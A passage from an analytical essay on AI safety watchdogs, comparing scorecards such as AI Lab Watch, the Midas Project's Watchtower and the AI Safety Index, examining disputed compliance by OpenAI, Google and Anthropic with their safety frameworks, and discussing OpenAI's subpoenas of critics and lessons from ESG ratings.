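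OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It said it shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks, and that the Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices fit specific regulations. This helps explain why the system cards follow the Preparedness Framework, but not where OpenAI published its loss-of-control assessment. OpenAI might argue that using exploratory tiers was not yet practicable, or that it reported the assessment elsewhere. The first argument would excuse a missing tier, but not a missing summary of the assessment, which SB 53 requires when a company releases a new model. The Midas Project would therefore have a stronger case if it focused on the summary.

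As of early December 2026, California doesn't appear to have taken any public action over these claims, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have added the tiers. The Attorney General's office doesn't comment on possible investigations, so we can't infer much from the state's silence.

### Google's updated Deep Think

The Midas Project's claim about Google depends on a guess about which model customers were using. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard reasoning problems. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

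When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. In a second reply, Google said it had also done additional evaluations, and that these had shown no safety reason to hold the model back. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out the following week with its own model card, the company's equivalent of a system card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along.

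The timing is suggestive but not proof. Some of the higher score could also come from longer reasoning by the same underlying model. But Google's rule depends on the increase in performance, whatever caused it, and this increase was surely material. If the additional evaluations covered the right dangers, Google may have kept its promise to test the model, but customers had no published results to check for the first week.

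### Anthropic's open change

Anthropic openly changed its rule on 24 February 2026, when it released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy without the promise to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Futurism dates the promise to 2023 and calls it Anthropic's core safety commitment. According to The Greek Courier (2026), Anthropic replaced its hard commitments with "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals and will grade its own progress. It may still delay a model if it has a significant lead, or if there is strong evidence that its competitors also have robust safeguards. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* reports that Anthropic "will not necessarily" delay if competitors lack those safeguards.

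Anthropic's main reason was that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. This could well be true, but every company can make the same argument about its competitors. Google's 2025 framework already allowed its adoption of the safeguards to depend on what the rest of the industry did. Gallagher accepts part of Anthropic's argument. She thinks the policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone, and she wants common standards that no company writes for itself.

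Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a different reason. He said the pause rule created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, because finding otherwise could force a ruinous slowdown. He didn't think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments. His concern is plausible, since dangerous-capability evaluations often leave room for interpretation. But Anthropic could have kept the pause and reduced the pressure by letting outsiders decide whether a model had crossed a threshold.

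A company that secretly breaks a rule misleads everyone who relies on it. Anthropic published its changes and the reasons for them, as the Seoul text requires, so customers, employees and governments could respond. SB 53 did not prevent the changes, because the Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary. But an open change can matter more than a violation. xAI ignored its honesty threshold for one coding model, whereas Anthropic removed the promise to pause for all its future models.

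The new policy may also conflict with the Seoul promise to hold back any model that exceeds a company's risk thresholds. That promise makes no exception for companies whose competitors are less careful. Whether Anthropic breaks it depends on which risks the company now treats as intolerable and whether it goes ahead with a model that exceeds its thresholds for those risks.

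## Can these trackers serve as ratings for investors or the public?

People use a rating to avoid repeating the research behind it. They can reasonably rely on one if the rater publishes a repeatable method, discloses its funding and interests, gives companies a chance to reply, updates its results regularly, and has some evidence beyond what companies choose to publish. AI Lab Watch and the Midas Project each meet some of these conditions, but not enough for investors or the public to rely on them as ratings. They work better as sources of leads for others to check.

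### How the two trackers measure up

AI Lab Watch's method was more transparent than that of Watchtower, the Midas Project's log. Stein-Perlman published his criteria, weights and scores, so anyone can redo the arithmetic, but he doesn't appear to have tested whether a second person would give the same scores. Readers can check Watchtower's entries one at a time, because each compares a specific promise with a document or release. The entries are a poor basis for ranking companies, though, since one company may have more of them only because the Midas Project examined it more closely.

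Both trackers look financially independent of the industry. AI Lab Watch had no funding at launch, and the Midas Project refuses direct contributions from the companies it monitors. Field (2025) reports in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* that the Midas Project took in less than $75,000 in 2024, according to Johnston.

Companies have had at most an informal right of reply. Stein-Perlman argued with critics in public and conceded some points, and the Midas Project sometimes asks for comment, as it did with Google over Deep Think. Neither seems to have routinely shown companies its findings before publishing them. AI Lab Watch also no longer meets the requirement for regular updates. Watchtower does, but a log that depends on one or two people can stop as suddenly as AI Lab Watch did.

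Both trackers rely mainly on public documents. *The OpenAI Files*, the Midas Project's 50-page report on OpenAI's change from a nonprofit into a profit-seeking company, also drew on confidential conversations with former employees. So a tiny nonprofit can obtain inside information, but readers then have to trust its account of what the sources said.

### The AI Safety Index

The best-resourced comparable effort is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which comes out twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence until 3 June on nine companies, covering 37 indicators in six domains. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered.

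Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F. Each expert graded only the domains they knew well, against absolute standards, and decided how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain grades, so the four indicators on existential safety (preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities) count for as much as the ten on information sharing.

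| Company | Overall | Score (max. 4.3) | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | F |
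| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

A panel's grades depend less on one person's quirks than a single researcher's do, and the survey lets companies add evidence. However, the institute keeps individual experts' grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. The gap between OpenAI and DeepMind is smaller than the difference between a C and a C+, and a different panel of seven experts might well have reversed their order.

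The survey also gives the institute less independent evidence than it might seem to, because companies write the answers themselves. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It doesn't grade how well companies protect their model weights, because they disclose so little about it.

The institute has interests of its own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that it has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several panelists share its concerns. Its indicators include whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, and whether the company answered the institute's own survey. One panelist, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, the advocacy group whose general counsel supported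 the Midas Project's accusation against OpenAI. None of this makes the grades wrong, and it would be hard to find experts with no opinion on AI risk. But someone who rejects the institute's view of the danger has less reason to accept its grades.

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the Index penalizes companies that release their model weights. Hendrycks had made much the same objection to AI Lab Watch. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which measures disclosure rather than safety, the five companies with open weights outscored the eight others. But Mistral earned no points there for basic information about its model.

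### Do the scorecards agree?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, asked the narrower question of whether the 16 companies that signed the eight White House commitments of 2023 had published evidence of keeping them. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for each indicator if its own publications up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence that it was doing what the indicator required. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. The team also published every score with its justification, which makes this the most repeatable of the scorecards.

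Companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple did not sign until July 2024. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only 17% is possible, because the other five companies earned at most two of the three available points.

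This table compares the results with two July 2025 scorecards, AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025).

| Company | AI Lab Watch | AI Safety Index | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 27% | 2.64 (C+) | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 21% | 1.76 (C-) | 77% (Google) |
| OpenAI | 17% | 2.10 (C) | 83% |
| Meta | 5% | 1.06 (D) | 67% |
| xAI | 3% | 1.23 (D) | not scored |
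| Microsoft | 3% | not graded | 73% |
| DeepSeek | 1% | 0.37 (F) | not scored |

AI Lab Watch and the Index broadly agree. Their scores for the six companies that both covered have a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But they disagree about second place. AI Lab Watch's table had DeepMind ahead of OpenAI. Four days after the date on that table, the institute published a press release titled *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025).

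The two scorecards mostly differ in what they cover. In the Index, OpenAI did better than DeepMind on current harms and governance, neither of which was a category in AI Lab Watch. If we average the letter grades for the other four domains, OpenAI's lead almost disappears (1.75 against 1.68). The Index also put DeepMind ahead on existential safety, the domain closest to Stein-Perlman's concerns.

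Microsoft's results differ far more, because Stein-Perlman asked whether companies were preparing for extreme risks, while Wang and colleagues asked whether they had documented fairly modest promises. Wang and colleagues also scored generously, giving eight companies all four points for watermarking audio and images even though those companies made no models that produce either.

The scorecards' agreement on the top companies is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three depend heavily on the same company documents. A company that publishes a lot will tend to do well on all of them, whether it is safer or just more open. The 2026 Index also used AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research, and took its indicators for safety frameworks and some of the evidence from the nonprofit SaferAI. The agreement would be more convincing if one rater had inspected the companies' internal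 records and reached the same ranking.

### Why first place doesn't mean safe

Anthropic came first on both AI Lab Watch, with 27%, and the Index, with a C+. An early commenter on AI Lab Watch warned that readers would confuse relative and absolute responsibility, and that a company could come first and still cause a catastrophe. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI 83% because it had published adequate evidence for 25 of 30 indicators, which does not mean it was safer than Anthropic.

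The Index's absolute standards help, since every company can fail them. But they measure companies' practices, and the practices needed for safety depend on how capable the models are. Anthropic's score barely changed between mid-2025 and July 2026, rising from 2.64 to 2.66. During that time, the company developed Mythos, a model that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. The same grade probably represents more danger in 2026 than it did a year earlier.

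### Campaigning and the subpoena

The trackers contribute most by reading documents that few other people read. Few reporters have time to compare every new system card with the developer's safety framework, and without Stein-Perlman and the Midas Project, the disputes over Grok Code Fast 1 and GPT-5.3-Codex might have received little attention. But when several news outlets report an accusation from the same tracker, readers may think that several people have confirmed it.

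The Midas Project also campaigns against companies it monitors. It organized an open letter, with more than 10,000 signatures, asking OpenAI to be transparent about its restructuring into a for-profit company. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics (with Tyler Johnston)*, Johnston discussed applying the tactics of animal-rights watchdogs to AI companies. Campaigners benefit from striking accusations and have little incentive to publicize cases where a company kept its word. Johnston did point out the main weakness in his own claim that OpenAI's models had reached the Critical threshold. But readers can't tell how often OpenAI keeps its promises from a list of alleged violations.

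Campaigning also made the Midas Project a target. On 19 August 2025, a process server working for OpenAI came to Johnston's home in Oklahoma while he was away. He and the Midas Project each received a 15-page subpoena in OpenAI's lawsuit with Elon Musk, who was trying to stop the restructuring. OpenAI asked whether Musk had funded the Midas Project. It also asked for the source, amount and date of all the group's funding, and for all its documents and communications about OpenAI's governance and structure, which would have included the confidential interviews for *The OpenAI Files*.

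OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits critical of it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). They included the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the Index, and Encode, the organization of one of the Index's panelists. Both have therefore been in legal conflict with a company the Index grades, although OpenAI still came second.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that after Musk sued, several organizations campaigned in support of his opposition to the restructuring. Kwon described some of them, including the Midas Project, as "suddenly newly formed", and said this raised questions about who was funding them and whether they were coordinating. His posts appear in *OpenAI #15* on thezvi, the blog of Zvi Mowshowitz, who strongly criticizes the subpoenas. Kwon also defended the broad wording of the subpoena to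 Encode as standard language that lawyers on each side negotiate down.

Johnston replied that neither he nor the Midas Project was involved in the lawsuit, and that they had never spoken to Musk or taken his money. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he said he would gladly have answered a question about Musk's funding. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask that question, but that reason doesn't explain why the company needed the names of unrelated donors or everything the Midas Project had written about its structure. The theory of a link to Musk was also weak, since the Midas Project had criticized Musk's company xAI. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that the requests' relevance to the lawsuit was hard to see and that targeting nonprofits this way was "really oppressive". Johnston's lawyers told him he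 didn't have to produce everything.

Johnston then tried to buy legal insurance. He said that every insurer turned him down, and that at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Landymore, in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*, quotes him suggesting that making an organization uninsurable is a way to constrain its speech. Johnston's account doesn't show that OpenAI intended this result. Still, the Midas Project needs insurance because it publicly accuses large companies of breaking the law, and without coverage even a lawsuit it would win could shut it down.

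### What investors could learn from ESG ratings

OpenAI filed for a stock market listing in June 2026 and Anthropic was preparing one (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*), so investors may want safety ratings. No investor seems to have publicly cited either tracker as a reason for a decision, but investors rarely publish their reasons. The nearest hint is Johnston's remark that OpenAI's subpoena covered every potential investor the Midas Project had spoken to, which doesn't show that any of them used its findings.

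Investors already buy ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings that six major agencies gave 924 companies in 2014. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, compared with 0.99 for credit ratings. One reason for the difference is that creditworthiness has a fairly clear meaning, the probability that a borrower will default. AI safety is more like ESG, because people disagree about what good performance is.

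To find out why the agencies disagreed, Berg and colleagues sorted 709 indicators into 64 categories and separated three causes:

- **Measurement** explained 56% of the disagreement. For example, one agency might judge labor practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases.
- **Scope** explained 38%. One agency might count lobbying, for example, while another ignored it.
- **Weights** explained only 6%.

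They also found that an agency that gave a company a high score in one category tended to give it high scores in others. This is a reason to worry about any scorecard by a single researcher who already has a favorite company.

AI Lab Watch and the AI Safety Index agreed much more closely than ESG agencies do, but agreement was easier because they compared only six companies, some of which had done very little. If AI scorecards otherwise resemble ESG ratings, the weights are probably the least important cause of disagreement. Critics who focus on them would learn more by having two raters score the same company on the same criterion.

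Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) found that ESG ratings contain useful information despite the noise, especially about how ESG relates to stock returns. AI trackers have no comparable record to be tested against. They also mostly assess the danger a company poses to the world, which can be very different from the financial risk to its shareholders. A company could neglect safety and remain a good investment, particularly when the fines under SB 53 are small.

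The European Union's rules for ESG ratings have applied since 2 July 2026, and providers already in the market had until 2 November to apply for authorization or stop, according to *ESG Rating Providers*, a page from ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator. Providers must disclose their methods, review them at least once a year, and stay independent of political and economic influence. Before issuing a company's first rating, they must give the company at least two full working days to point out factual errors. The legal entity that issues the ratings can't also sell consulting or auditing services.

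Nonprofits that publish ratings for non-commercial purposes are exempt unless they charge companies to be rated or charge users for access. AI Lab Watch and the Midas Project would probably fall outside the law anyway. It covers providers based outside the EU only when they distribute ratings by subscription or contract to certain European companies, investors or public bodies. Watchtower also doesn't assign ratings. A business that sold AI safety grades to European investors might be covered if regulators treated AI safety as a social or governance factor.

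An exempt tracker can still adopt these rules voluntarily. Giving two days' notice would have few drawbacks for the Midas Project if it saved copies of the documents first, and might have clarified which model Deep Think was running on.

### Who should write the standards?

Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, argues that independent auditing isn't enough if companies write the standards that the auditors apply. She writes that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its Frontier Compliance Framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to pass. She points to American accounting, where an expert nonprofit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the rules under a federal regulator's supervision. For AI, she cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark in which the government would set the outcomes and license competing private bodies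 to work out the technical methods.

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, has defended SB 53's flexibility. As Gallagher summarizes his view, the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so technologists should lead. Gallagher agrees that policymakers shouldn't write the technical details. They disagree mainly about whether the technologists can work for the companies that have to meet the standards.

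Ball is right to worry about speed, because a law that had required the biology test that OpenAI's o3 nearly saturated would soon have been useless. Berg, Jay and colleagues similarly oppose standardizing ESG ratings because it would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could learn to manipulate. These are arguments against freezing the tests, but they don't show that companies should choose their own.

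Governments could start by standardizing what companies disclose. Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has met them, and that companies report on their progress, for example after six months. A rule could also require a company to state in advance which test results would change its conclusion about a model. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues examined included a concrete statement of this kind. Such a rule would let companies keep changing their tests while giving outsiders something definite to check. But it would not stop a company from setting a threshold far too high. Someone outside the company would need the authority to reject the threshold, and neither a tracker nor an auditor who only checks compliance has that authority.
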